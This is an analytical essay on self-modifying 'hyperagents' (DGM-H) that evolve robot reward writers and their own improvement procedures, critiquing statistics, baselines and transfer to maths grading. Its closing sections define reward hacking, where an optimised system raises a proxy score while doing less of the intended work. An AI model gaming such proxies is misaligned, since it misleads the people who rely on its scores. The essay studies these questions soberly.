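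This is real advice on reward design and matches the usual pattern for quadrupeds, but not all of its details are clearly good. If the error is squared, a robot that should walk at 0.5 metres per second earns 61–78% of the tracking reward by standing still, and one that is off by 0.1 metres per second loses only 1–2%. Such a wide term guides the robot from the start of training but rewards precision only slightly. The model was free to depart from the template, so the advice may have done little harm.

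### How the meta agent changed

While the reward writer accumulated advice about robots, the meta agent acquired tools for deciding what to edit. Zhang and colleagues describe several of these tools from their runs.

One version of the meta agent reads up to ten files of earlier results, counts successes and failures, collects error messages and adds a summary to its own prompt. The idea is sensible, but the published code is crude because it counts a result as a success only if the file contains a field marked "success" or "correct". The robot task is scored from 0 to 1, so unless its files also contain such a field, the code would count even excellent walking results as failures.

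Another version bases its plan on the number of iterations left. When more than five remain, its prompt suggests fundamental changes. When three to five remain, it suggests refinements, and after that only bug fixes and cautious adjustments. In a run of 100 iterations, the prompt would suggest fundamental changes for about the first 95.

A performance tracker stores each generation's score and computes a trend, which is the average of the last five scores minus the average of the five before them. But successive generations can come from different branches of the archive, so a rising trend may partly reflect which parents the system happened to choose.

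The most interesting addition is a memory file in which the meta agent writes notes for its successors. Several entries track versions of the paper reviewer. Generation 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, generation 64 was better balanced, and generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time. In the notes, the meta agent blames an overcorrection in generation 65 and plans a prompt that combines the strengths of generations 55 and 64. One entry also covers the walking robot, but it lists only the two best scores and doesn't explain why those rewards worked.

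The instruction did not ask for these abilities, as Zhang and colleagues stress, but the starting code hinted at two of them. The meta agent's main function took the location of past results and the number of iterations left as inputs, with comments explaining both, but used neither. A competent programmer would probably connect them to the prompt. Analysing results and planning around the remaining iterations are therefore less surprising than the memory file, for which the starting code had no obvious place.

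It is also hard to tell from the code alone how much these tools helped. According to a review of Zhang and colleagues' released code, written for a knowledge-base project called Commonplace, most of the learning signal comes from the tests and the selection of parents, and little from self-analysis. This fits the starting meta agent, which makes changes without being told to look at results, but it fits the later ones less well, since their notes on the paper reviewer include conclusions drawn from failures. A run with a frozen meta agent is a better test than interpreting the code or the notes.

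### Learning the interface or learning to design rewards

Much of the early improvement came from learning what the task's software would accept. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this about paper review, where the first agent scored zero because it gave its verdicts in the wrong format. Its language model may already have been able to judge papers. The robot task had a similar but less severe problem, since a few of the first agent's rewards ran and trained the robot to walk, though poorly.

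The scoring makes fixing code failures especially valuable at first. Suppose that every reward that runs produces a policy with a score of 0.7, but only one in ten runs and the rest score zero. The agent's average is 0.07, and it has a 27% chance of getting at least one working reward out of three in the short test. Making every reward run raises the average to 0.7. If better reward design then raises scores by a tenth, the average rises by only another 0.07. A search that selects on the average will therefore tend to fix the code failures before it yields much knowledge of how robots move.

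The list of variables in generation 8 is part of the interface. It gave the reward writer roughly the information that Eureka gets from an extract of the simulator's code before it writes anything. A researcher could have pasted in the same list in a few minutes. The system still improved its reward-design procedure without help, but this provides little evidence about whether an agent can discover better ways of designing rewards than people have.

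The templates are better evidence of learning about design. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet had probably seen many rewards of this form in training, so the meta agent may only have prompted the reward writer to use what the model had already learned. To separate the two kinds of progress, one could add only the list of variables to the first agent's prompt, then add the templates, and measure the rewards each time. Zhang and colleagues' experiments measure whole agents and don't make this comparison.

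The held-out task, raising the robot's torso as high as possible, is a partial substitute because knowing how to walk isn't enough to do well on it. But the code uses the robot section of the published prompt only when a task has the walking task's label. Mintlify lists a hopping task, presumably the held-out one, under a different label. If the test used that label, the reward writer would have received its general prompt, without the list or the templates. If the test used the walking label, the reward writer would have been advised to keep the torso near 0.32 metres, even though the goal was to raise it as high as possible.

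## The quadruped experiment and its results

Zhang and colleagues had DGM-H practise writing rewards that teach a Go2 robot to walk, then tested it on writing rewards meant to raise the robot's torso as high as possible. The hyperagent never saw the height task during its 100 iterations of self-modification, and it got no feedback between attempts at the test. The test score therefore measures how well the evolved hyperagent writes rewards for a new task without feedback.

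The commanded speeds in the walking task range from 0.2 to 0.8 metres per second, according to Mintlify, and the score depends on the mean squared error in speed. Zhang and colleagues published the memory file from one run, in which the best reward writer listed had reached a score of 0.802.

The agent with the highest walking score in each run goes on to the height test. It writes six rewards for the height task, the system trains a policy on each, and the test score is the average of the six results. Picking the agent by its walking score can't inflate its height score, so this test avoids the selection bias that arises when agents are selected and tested on the same task.

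Each method had five runs, and each run also covered paper review, with GPT-4o judging the papers. A DGM-H run used about 83.6 million tokens in total. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the rewards at temperature zero, so the six rewards from one agent may be quite similar, and the six trials may reflect luck in training more than the range of rewards the agent can write.

### Why rewarding height produces standing

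The default reward for the height task is the torso's height at each moment. Training on it always produces a robot that stands as tall as it can and stays there. A jump starts with a crouch, which lowers the reward, and we can use mechanics to calculate how much the rest of the jump must gain to make up for that loss.

Suppose the robot crouches a distance d below its standing height, pushes off with constant acceleration, rises H above its standing height, and lands by reversing the push. Let v be its speed at take-off and g the acceleration due to gravity, so that v² = 2gH. Compared with standing still, the total reward changes in proportion to:

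gain in the air = (2/3)H × 2v/g

loss while crouched = 2 × (2/3)d × 2d/v

The gain divided by the loss is H²/d², so hopping earns more reward than standing only if the robot rises further above its standing height than it crouches below it. A hop that dips 10 centimetres and rises 5 earns back a quarter of what it loses. A clumsy jump can also forfeit most of the remaining reward because, according to Mintlify's documentation, the four-second episode ends early if the robot tilts by more than 10 degrees.

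The test score may give more credit for jumps than the default reward does. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the task for a different search method and scored each policy by the greatest height, in metres, that the quadruped's torso reached. By that measure, any hop that lifts the torso above its standing height scores higher than standing. If Zhang and colleagues scored the task in the same way, even a perfect learner trained on the default reward could end up standing and get a lower test score as a result.

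Zhang and colleagues describe the default reward as directly rewarding the performance measure. It is a weak baseline for reward design because it includes no expert's ideas about how to make a robot jump. In Eureka's experiments, it would count as the sparse reward, and there would be a separate human-written reward for comparison. The height task has no such human-written reward, so its results can't show whether DGM-H designs rewards better than people do.

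### Test scores

For each method, the table gives the median of its five runs on the height task, with the 95% interval, and its median accuracy on the paper review test.

| Method | Height score | Interval | Paper review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial agent | 0.060 | – | 0.0 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0–0.090 | 0.0 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.116 | 0.0–0.348 | 0.0 |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0.213 | 0.180–0.348 | 0.0 |
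| DGM customised by hand | 0.348 | 0.305–0.385 | 0.590 |
| Default reward | 0.348 | – | – |
| DGM-H | 0.372 | 0.355–0.436 | 0.710 |

The 95% intervals come from bootstrapping, which draws five values at random from the five runs, with repeats allowed, takes their median, and does this 1,000 times. With only five runs, the median is the worst run about 5.8% of the time and the best run equally often. Both exceed the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval stretches from the worst run to the best. Zhang and colleagues list individual runs of another experiment in a table, and the intervals there match the lowest and highest values exactly.

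All five DGM-H runs on the robot task beat the default reward, though the worst did so by only 0.007. That run still beat the best run with a fixed meta agent, the best run without an archive, and the best run of the original DGM.

Much of the difference between methods probably comes from rewards that failed outright. A reward that doesn't run scores 0, and one that makes the robot stand tall scores 0.348. Two standing rewards and four failures average 0.116, the median without an archive. One standing reward and five failures average 0.058, close to the initial agent's 0.060. Other mixtures could give the same averages, but these would fit how often the initial agent's rewards failed.

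A reward writer that always returned the default reward would score 0.348, achieving 92% of DGM-H's improvement over the initial agent. This would be very easy, because the default reward is presumably one of the task's inputs. The agents produced with a fixed meta agent typically scored lower, at 0.213.

The remaining 0.024 is the part of the result that most clearly reflects better reward design. If the score is in metres, that is 2.4 centimetres of extra height. This gain matters more than its size suggests, because Zhang and colleagues report that DGM-H's rewards almost always led to jumping, while the customised DGM often got stuck at standing tall.

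### Whether the differences are significant

Zhang and colleagues report that DGM-H scored significantly higher (p < 0.05) than the original DGM, the version without an archive and the version with a fixed meta agent. They name the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs the runs of two methods and uses the sign and size of each difference. If the methods were equally good, each of five differences would be as likely to be positive as negative, giving 32 equally likely patterns of signs. The two most extreme patterns are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, which is above 0.05.

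An exact two-sided test on five pairs therefore can't reach p < 0.05. The reported figure could have come from a one-sided test, which gives 0.031, or from an approximation meant for larger samples, which gives 0.043. It could also have come from testing individual trials instead of runs, which allows smaller values but treats six rewards written by one agent as if they were independent.

The runs have no natural pairs, so a test for two separate groups fits better. If every run of one method beats every run of the other, the exact two-sided rank-sum test gives p = 2/252 ≈ 0.008. That applies to all three comparisons, assuming the intervals are the ranges of the runs, and p stays below 0.05 after multiplying by three to correct for the number of comparisons. The differences look real, although the test as described could not have established them.

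The comparison with the customised DGM is much less clear. Zhang and colleagues report no significant difference, and the published medians and intervals are compatible with rank-sum p-values from about 0.06 to 0.42. With five runs per method, a moderate advantage for DGM-H could easily go undetected.

### The customised DGM as a rival

The comparison with the customised DGM is the most interesting, because it tests a method of improvement that an agent wrote for itself against one that people adapted to the task. The customised DGM's fixed prompt includes the task, a report on the results and the code of both agents.

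The prompt may have limited the method by directing the model to propose an improvement that is not specific to any task instance, and to prefer general abilities to narrow fixes. This wording is left over from the coding version, where it discouraged tools useful for only one piece of software. But the list of simulator variables that helped DGM-H so much was a narrow fix. A person who knew this could have reworded the prompt to request such documentation.

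Even with this possible handicap, the customised DGM matched the default reward. The experiment therefore shows that DGM-H can do without a hand-adapted improvement prompt, which saves human work, but not that it improves reward writing better than a well-adapted prompt would.

### How paper review affects the robot scores

The three methods that did significantly worse on the robot all had a median score of 0 on paper review. For each method, even the agent picked for the paper test got nothing right in at least three of the five runs, which suggests that the agents in those runs never learned to give a verdict in the required format.

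This could have slowed their progress on the robot. An agent that gets none of the first ten papers right fails the short test, and the three rewards it then doesn't write count as 0. Suppose two agents would average 0.7 and 0.3 on walking, and neither can review papers. With full testing, their average scores over both tasks would be 0.35 and 0.15. Failing the short test halves these to 0.175 and 0.075. If the better agent's score is the midpoint in the selection formula and both agents have the same number of children, the better agent would be 4.2 times as likely as the other to become a parent with full testing, but only 1.9 times as likely with the halved scores.

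In the original DGM and the version with a fixed meta agent, the search would therefore select less strongly for good reward writers and test them on half as many trials. Without an archive, each new agent automatically becomes the next parent, so the short test can affect only the choice of agent for the final test and the feedback available during the search.

DGM-H was subject to the same rule but overcame it, which is an advantage when the goal is to improve at both tasks. But its gain over a fixed meta agent, from 0.213 to 0.372, may come partly from learning how to answer "accept" or "reject". Running each method on the robot task alone would show how much of the gain comes from better rewards.

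The robot scores may also come from agents that specialize in the robot task. In the main results, every DGM-H run scored at least 0.590 on papers and 0.355 on the robot, so the average of the two should never fall below 0.47. In a side experiment with the same selection rule, that average had a median of 0.532, but its interval started at 0.384. The most likely explanation is that the side experiment tested one agent per run on both tasks, while the main results used the best agent for each task separately.

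That side experiment tested whether DGM-H could improve how it chose parents. DGM-H started with random selection, and in every run the meta agent soon wrote rules that gave a bonus to agents with few children. The median rose to 0.491, compared with 0.428 for fixed random selection and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was significant.

### The walking prompt on the height task

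The scores suggest but don't prove that the height test used the walking section of the best reward writer's prompt. Nearly all of the rewards probably ran, because if one in six had failed, the other five would have needed to average 0.426 for a run to reach even 0.355, the lowest DGM-H result. The initial agent's rewards often failed to run, and the list of variables in the walking section is the most obvious reason for the improvement.

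If the section did apply, most of its design advice was wrong for the task. A robot that kept its torso near the recommended 0.32 metres would score about 0.32, less than one that simply stood tall. Every DGM-H run scored above 0.348, so the rewards cannot have followed the advice on height.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet therefore probably came up with the idea of jumping when it read the description of the height task. The evolved prompt made it more likely that this idea would become working code. If the section did not apply, the idea is even more likely to have come from Claude, because the general prompt contains no advice on robots.

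The two tasks also share a robot, a simulator and a set of variables, so a list memorised on one is just as useful on the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one robot and two tasks. A different robot with unfamiliar variables would be a harder test of whether the agent had learned to design rewards, because the memorised list would no longer help.

### The missing comparison with a reward search

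Zhang and colleagues did not run Eureka or a similar search on the height task. Such a search would train up to 80 policies on that task and use their scores to revise the reward, whereas the evolved reward writer gets no scores. If Eureka found a better jump, that would show the value of feedback on the task, not that Eureka's prompts produce better first drafts.

The two approaches also use computing time differently. A DGM-H run trains up to about 600 policies before the test, but then only one for each new reward. If both methods produced equally good rewards, DGM-H would need fewer trained policies in total from the eighth new task onwards (608 against 640). For a single task, the search would need far fewer.

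A fairer comparison of the procedures would hold the feedback constant. One could compare a single untested reward from Eureka's opening prompt with a single reward from the evolved writer. One could also put the evolved writer inside Eureka's loop and give both versions the same 80 policies. The first comparison seems especially important because Eureka's prompt already includes the kind of information that DGM-H took several generations to add.

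### Later experiments

Iacob and colleagues come closest to replicating the robot experiment. They kept the walking and height tasks but used a different language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and a different search method. Their search chooses parents partly by their descendants' performance, which DGM-H's selection rule does not use. Each search had 125 evaluations, roughly a fifth of the number of policies a DGM-H run can train.

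The experiment consisted of five searches with walking as the only practice task. The selected agent from each search was tested on six height trials. The average score was 0.306, below the default reward's 0.348, and the median was 0.302. Three of the five searches produced a policy that jumped, but the threshold for a jump was 0.3494 metres, about a millimetre above the default reward's score, so a search could pass with a very small hop.

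Five other searches used a curriculum, in which practice gets harder over time. The robot first practiced ordinary walking, then had to deal with an obstacle that grew larger as the search went on. All five searches produced a jump. The average height score rose to 0.365 and the median to 0.361, while the standard deviation across trials fell from 0.128 to 0.053. The curriculum searches used about 11% more tokens.

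Iacob and colleagues write that their results match those of DGM-H at about a quarter of the cost. The comparison is fair for the curriculum, whose median falls within the range of DGM-H's runs. Practice on walking alone, which is closer to the original experiment, fell short of DGM-H's results. The different model, the smaller number of evaluations, or the different search could explain the shortfall.

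It is also unclear how much the curriculum helped. A gap as large as five out of five searches versus three out of five would arise by chance about 44% of the time. The averages differ more convincingly, but the 30 trials behind each come from only five searches. If the effect is real, it may be partly because getting past an obstacle resembles jumping more than ordinary walking does. People chose the obstacle, so that part of the gain would come from the practice they set, not from anything the agents discovered about rewards.

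A second group, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), reran the original system as a baseline for their own method in *Predict Before You Modify*. Their method adds a program that forecasts how a proposed edit will change the results on each task. If the forecast is worse than the parent's score, the meta agent gets one chance to revise the edit before testing. The forecasting program also evolves, and a new version replaces the old one only if it predicts later results more accurately. This could be useful in reward design, where testing an edit means training several policies.

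In five runs of 40 generations on paper review and walking together, forecasting raised the median joint result by 3.9%. This result is the best score found so far, averaged over the whole run, so both early progress and a good final agent raise it. The walking result also improved, and the advantage remained when both methods had the same token budget. However, Xie and colleagues scored the robot only on walking, the task used during the search. Their experiment therefore supports the finding that such a system can improve at its practice task, but it provides no evidence about the height test.

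Neither group ran the robot experiment with a fixed meta agent, so the only direct evidence that self-revision improves reward design on a held-out robot task is still the comparison between 0.372 and 0.213 in Zhang and colleagues' original experiment. Stronger models could also change the result in either direction. Iacob and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for other tasks but not for reward design. A model that made fewer mistakes about the simulator would leave the search with less to fix.

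## Whether a better improvement procedure carries over to new tasks

A hyperagent's task agent can get better at writing rewards, and its meta agent can get better at improving the task agent. The height test directly measures only the reward writing. The higher score with self-revision (0.372, against 0.213 with a fixed meta agent) suggests that the meta agents improved too, but each score belongs to a task agent that came out of a long search. A more direct test is to freeze a meta agent from a finished run, give it a poor task agent for an unfamiliar task, and measure how much it can improve that agent.

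### Measuring the improver

Zhang and colleagues call their measure improvement@k, or imp@k. A fixed meta agent starts with a task agent A and may produce up to k new task agents by editing A and its descendants. If S is the score on a set of tasks, then

imp@k = max S(A′) − S(A), over the new task agents A′.

The meta agent can't edit itself during the test, so the measure reflects the skill it arrived with.

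Taken literally, the formula picks the new agent with the best test score, which would reward luck. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues pick the agent with the best score on separate validation tasks and report its gain on the test tasks. Suppose the starting agent scores 0.10 on the test and the meta agent produces three new ones:

| New agent | Validation score | Test score |
| --- | --- | --- |
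| A₁ | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| A₂ | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A₃ | 0.45 | 0.48 |

A₂ has the best validation score, so imp@3 is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Picking by test score would give 0.38.

The measure counts gains of the same size equally, although going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than going from 0 to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter when both meta agents have the same starting point. That is true when ranking them, but the starting point still determines which skill the test measures.

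### From robot rewards to grading mathematics

The unfamiliar task was grading solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The task agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines. It labels the proposed solution as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct, and its score is the share of its labels that match those of human experts. OpenAI's o4-mini did the grading and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the editing. Training, validation and testing each used 100 problems.

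Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of five earlier DGM-H runs on paper review and robot rewards. They chose the one whose descendants had improved on it the most, using a growth score:

G(i) = (1/n) Σⱼ (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d(i, j).

αᵢ is the score of hyperagent i, the sum covers its n descendants, and d(i, j) is the number of generations between i and j. A hyperagent that scores 0.40, with children at 0.50 and 0.30 and a grandchild at 0.70, has a growth score of (0.06 − 0.06 + 0.108)/3 = 0.036. Selecting by growth score targets editing skill more directly than selecting by task score, but imperfectly, because the child's own meta agent produced the grandchild and a hyperagent with a low score has more room for its descendants to improve.

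Zhang and colleagues also transferred each half of the hyperagent alone, resetting the other to its original code, to find out which half mattered. The table shows the gain on the test problems after 50 iterations.

| Transferred | Gains in the five runs, from lowest to highest | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither half | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Only the task agent | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
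| Only the meta agent | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both halves | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Every run that transferred only the meta agent beat every run without transfer. If transfer made no difference, a result at least this extreme would have a probability of about 0.008 (two-sided rank-sum test). This is the strongest evidence that DGM-H had improved its improvement procedure and not just its task agents.

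Agents from the customised DGM runs had a median gain of 0.0 in a similar test. A hand-written prompt still determines what to change in that system, so the result may reflect the prompt more than the agents' ability to edit code.

### How much of the gain is formatting

The initial grader scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format. The language model behind it could probably already grade quite well. ProofAutoGrader, a prompt hand-written by the benchmark's creators, scores 0.670 on the same test problems, above the transferred hyperagents' median of 0.630.

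The individual results also suggest that the format was the main obstacle. Of the 20 runs in the table, nine gained 0.19 or less and eleven gained 0.54 or more. If grading skill had built up gradually, some runs would probably have landed in between. Instead, it seems that each run either found the right format and got most of the available score at once, or never found it.

A meta agent that reads earlier results before editing would notice such a problem quickly, but the initial meta agent isn't told to read them. Zhang and colleagues credit features such as memory and performance tracking, but they didn't remove these features one at a time to test this. The skill that transferred could be as simple as checking what went wrong last time, which is useful in almost any job, including reward design. That would be a much narrower achievement than readers might infer from the jump from 0 to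 0.630.

Zhang and colleagues also started a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a grader that already worked, as its task agent, and ran the system for 200 iterations. The best grader it found scored 0.700 on the test problems, a gain of three problems out of 100. On the full benchmark, which includes the problems used in the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601.

The improvement on the full benchmark came from solutions in the middle of the grading scale. ProofAutoGrader tended to call a flawed solution either correct or worthless. The new grader recognised 43 almost correct solutions instead of 13, and 72 partial ones instead of 47, though it also marked down more of the fully correct ones. This is a change in grading rather than a formatting fix. But Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with the initial meta agent, so it doesn't show that the transferred meta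 agent was any better at making such changes.

Nobody tested transfer in the other direction, into reward design. The meta agents had already practised on robot rewards, among other tasks, and mathematics was the new one. A transferred meta agent would probably help at first, because the initial reward writer had a similar problem with variables that didn't exist, and the error messages would have shown it. It is an open question whether it would also help with the harder part, such as finding a reward that makes a robot jump.

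### Limits to compounding

If self-improvement compounds, each gain should make later gains larger or quicker. Zhang and colleagues tested this by continuing to run DGM-H on mathematics grading for 200 iterations and letting the meta agents edit themselves. Runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from the initial agent. The difference was not significant.

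The initial agent had therefore almost caught up. It couldn't improve the grader in 50 iterations with its meta agent frozen, but it did once it could revise its meta agent and had more time. The transferred hyperagents had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations with frozen meta agents, and 200 iterations of full self-modification added only 0.010. Their advantage appears to shrink over time rather than compound.

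However, the test may have left little room for compounding to show. If o4-mini can't grade much better than 0.7 with any prompt, every method will end up near that score. Zhang and colleagues report that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations in all their settings, and suggest that the fixed tasks and fixed evaluation may be responsible. They also write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

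Another limit appeared in the side experiment where hyperagents rewrote the rule for choosing parents, which is part of the search itself. Their bonus for agents with few children came from versions of a standard formula called the upper confidence bound:

priority = normalised score + w × √(ln(N + 1) / (c + 1)),

where N is the total number of children in the archive, c is the number that this agent has, and w sets how much to favour neglected agents. With w = 0.5 and N = 20, an agent with a normalised score of 0.3 and no children gets a priority of 1.17. An agent with a score of 0.8 and nine children gets 1.08, so the weaker but untried agent goes first. Some later versions added bonuses for diverse or recent agents, or explored more when all the scores were similar.

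These are sensible rules that a knowledgeable programmer might write, but they did no better than the hand-made rule (0.491 against 0.532, not a significant difference). Zhang and colleagues think the evolved rules had become too complicated and sensitive.

The set-up may also have made it hard to find a good rule. At each iteration, the newest agent in the archive chose the parents, however badly it had scored. A good rule could therefore be replaced after one iteration, before its benefits appeared. Writing a better selection rule is a reasonable task for such a system, but this one had no way to test one rule against another.

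### A robot arm that rewrites its own instructions

In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) tested self-revision on a simulated robot arm that moves and stacks objects on a table. A language model, DeepSeek-flash, controls the arm directly by calling tools that measure the scene, move the gripper, and open or close it. The system revises the robot's operating instructions. The study trains no policy and uses no reward function, but it is relevant here because it separately measures whether the instructions improve and whether the method for revising them improves.

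Yang and Xu graded the system on a six-level scale from *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves:

| Level | What the system changes and keeps | Where performance improves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Nothing, or only changes that depend on people | – |
| L1 | How the robot does its tasks | The same task |
| L2 | The improvement procedure | The same task |
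| L3 | How the robot does its tasks | Other tasks |
| L4 | The improvement procedure | Other tasks |
| L5 | The improvement procedure, repeatedly | Other tasks, with independent evidence that each version of the procedure beats the last |

On this scale, two tasks differ only if they need different skills or the same skills in a different order. Picking up a cup from the top of a cabinet counts as the same task as picking one up from a table, but having to open the cabinet first would make it a different task.

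The arm's agent may change two parts of its instructions: general rules, which may not contain numbers, and facts about the robot, which must cite a measurement the robot made. In each generation, a language model reads the records of failed attempts and proposes new text. The system then runs each of 24 validation tasks three times with the old text and three times with the new. It keeps the new text if at least three more attempts succeed than with the old text and no more are unsafe. An attempt is unsafe if the arm or gripper touches the table.

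The agent may call its language model only 14 times per task. Yang and Xu chose this limit because the starting agent solved 47 of 51 pilot tasks without it, which left almost nothing to improve. With the limit, it solved 30.

With the instructions from each of five improvement runs, the system passed between 60 and 84 of 99 held-out episodes, compared with 42 with the starting instructions. These episodes required combinations of skills that the system had never practised, so Yang and Xu consider L3 met. The score fell to 24 with a simpler method that kept every change without testing it, partly because its lessons had started to name particular training tasks.

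Most of what the agent learned was how to use fewer model calls. It put a whole sequence of reaching, gripping, lifting and placing into a single call, while the arm did at least as much work as before. This carried over to new tasks but not to the one other language model that Yang and Xu tried. With a model from the Qwen family controlling the arm, one set of learned instructions lowered the number of successes from 21 to 13. A change in the DGM's coding tools did carry over to a different model, so transfer between tasks and transfer between models need separate tests.

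### Revising the method of revision

Yang and Xu also let the system rewrite its method text, which sets out how the proposing model should analyse failures and write rules. To test a new method, the system uses it in two short improvement runs that start from the original instructions, and counts successes in 144 episodes.

In the first attempt, the original method scored 117 and three rewritten ones scored 110 to 112. The rewrites were full of advice about this arm, such as how high to hover, which belonged in the instructions the method was supposed to help write. Yang and Xu then added a rule that the method must apply to any robot. In the second attempt, the original scored 83 and one of three rewrites scored 112, so the system adopted that rewrite.

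That comparison flattered the new method. The original had scored 117 the first time with almost the same wording, and it did badly the second time because one of its two runs went wrong. Yang and Xu therefore gave each method three fresh runs and tested the resulting instructions on held-out tasks:

| Method | Successes out of 99, run by run | Second held-out set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 42, 82, 42 | 33, 72, 33 |
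| Rewritten | 79, 84, 66 | 81, 75, 58 |

The rewritten method looks more reliable. All three of its runs improved the instructions, while two of the original method's three runs kept the starting text. But the original method's best run did about as well as the new method's best runs, and a gap this large between the two methods would arise by chance 15% of the time on one set and 10% on the other. With three runs each, that probability would only fall to 5% even if every run of the new method beat every run of the original. Yang and Xu conclude that the system made one change to its own method, with no clearly established advantage, so L4 remains uncertain.

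The system did not reach L5 because it failed a safety criterion that Yang and Xu had set before the test, which required that the new method's instructions cause no more unsafe episodes than the old one's. The new instructions caused two, and the old ones caused none. Both unsafe episodes were contacts that came from the same set of instructions. Part of a finger extends 12 millimetres below the gripper's tip, but the agent's tools report only the position of the tip, so the agent could not tell how close the finger was to the table. Two contacts are too few to show that the new method is less safe, especially since the old instructions ran out of calls more often, which gave the arm fewer chances to touch anything.

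The drift towards advice about one arm could also occur in reward design, because a program that revises a reward-design procedure can raise its practice score by storing facts about one robot, as DGM-H did with its list of variables. Such facts are useful in the reward writer, but they won't help the improver with a different job. The DGM-H meta agents did carry over to mathematics without any rule to keep them general, possibly because they had practised on two very different jobs, whereas the arm's method was tested on the same kinds of tasks that it had practised.

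### Robots that revise how they write rewards

Three surveys of self-improving robots from October and November 2026 give little sign of another system that recursively revises its reward-writing method. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the work they surveyed does not yet demonstrate physical recursive self-improvement as they define it. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, write that most of the systems they reviewed improve themselves but few make a recursive change. They count such a change as shown only if the revised improvement process outperforms a frozen one.

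The surveys separate rewards from improvement procedures differently from the four levels used so far. Zhou and colleagues count reward code as part of the improvement procedure because the robot doesn't use it while performing a task. By that definition, Eureka revises part of its improvement procedure whenever it rewrites a reward, but it designs and tests each reward on the same task. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a revised reward can change how the next policy learns while the procedure that writes rewards stays the same.

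Two other systems come closer:

- DERL, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, trains the component that generates rewards, using the performance of the resulting policies. This improves the reward writer itself, though apparently by a fixed training method.
- ENPIRE lets an agent rewrite the code that trains a robot's policy. In the experiment that Zhou and colleagues examined, inserting a pin, it practised and was scored on the same task.

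Han and colleagues also mention an attempt in simulated robotics where many iterations, and repairs by people, failed to produce the intended success.

Zhang and colleagues' quadruped experiment therefore seems the clearest case so far. Zhou and colleagues list hyperagents among digital systems, but under their own definition, evidence from a physics simulator counts, and jumping is a skill that walking doesn't require, so the experiment arguably belongs at L4. L5 would require comparing successive meta agents on reward design, each starting from the same reward writer with the same budget.

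Han and colleagues propose a general form for such a comparison. Let x₀ be the shared starting point, B the budget, and J the score on held-out tasks. The gain from an improver φ is

G(φ) = J(what φ makes of x₀ within B) − J(x₀),

and the advantage of a revised improver φ′ is the average of G(φ′) − G(φ) over repeated runs. They add that G(φ′) should itself be positive. If the starting score is 0.5, the old improver lowers it to 0.3 and the new one lowers it to 0.4, the new one has an advantage of 0.1 but has still made things worse.

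They recommend two versions of the test. For reward design, one version would give both meta agents the same records of past training runs and compare the reward writers they produce, which isolates how well each uses evidence. The other would let each meta agent choose its own experiments within the same budget. Zhang and colleagues' mathematics test is closer to the second, but they matched the number of iterations, not the computing time. An evolved meta agent may call its language model more often per iteration, so part of its advantage could come from the extra computation.

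Adapting the mathematics test to robot rewards would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. Five runs for each of two meta agents, with 50 iterations per run and six policies per iteration, would train up to 3,000 policies, about a quarter of the number that Eureka's searches needed for its 29 tasks.

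## How optimising for a score distorts the reward

A comparison of improvers is only as reliable as its final score, however many policies it trains. A higher score can mean that robots do the task better, or that the system has exploited a gap between the score and the task, which is called reward hacking. Reward hacking can occur in more places in an automated system than when a person tunes one reward by hand.

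### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It involves a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the system optimises instead. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

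J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy reward ranks policy π above π′, although π′ is better under the true reward. In one example, a household robot has three rooms to clean. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy assigns 1 to the attic and 0 to the other two.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 2 | 0 |

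A robot that switches from the second policy to the first improves its proxy score and does half as much useful work.

Leaving something out of a proxy isn't always harmful. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, it never ranks two fixed cleaning plans in the opposite order to the number of rooms cleaned. With randomised plans, it can. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic. The first cleans more rooms on average (1.5 against 1) but scores lower on the proxy (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when every randomised policy is allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

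By this standard, practically every benchmark score is hackable, including speed error and torso height. The definition is deliberately cautious, since it covers anything that could go wrong, whether or not training leads to it. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking in a way that is closer to what an engineer would worry about. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. The attic-only robot is hacking if it replaced a robot that usually cleaned two rooms, but not if it replaced one that cleaned nothing.

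### Where error enters an automated loop

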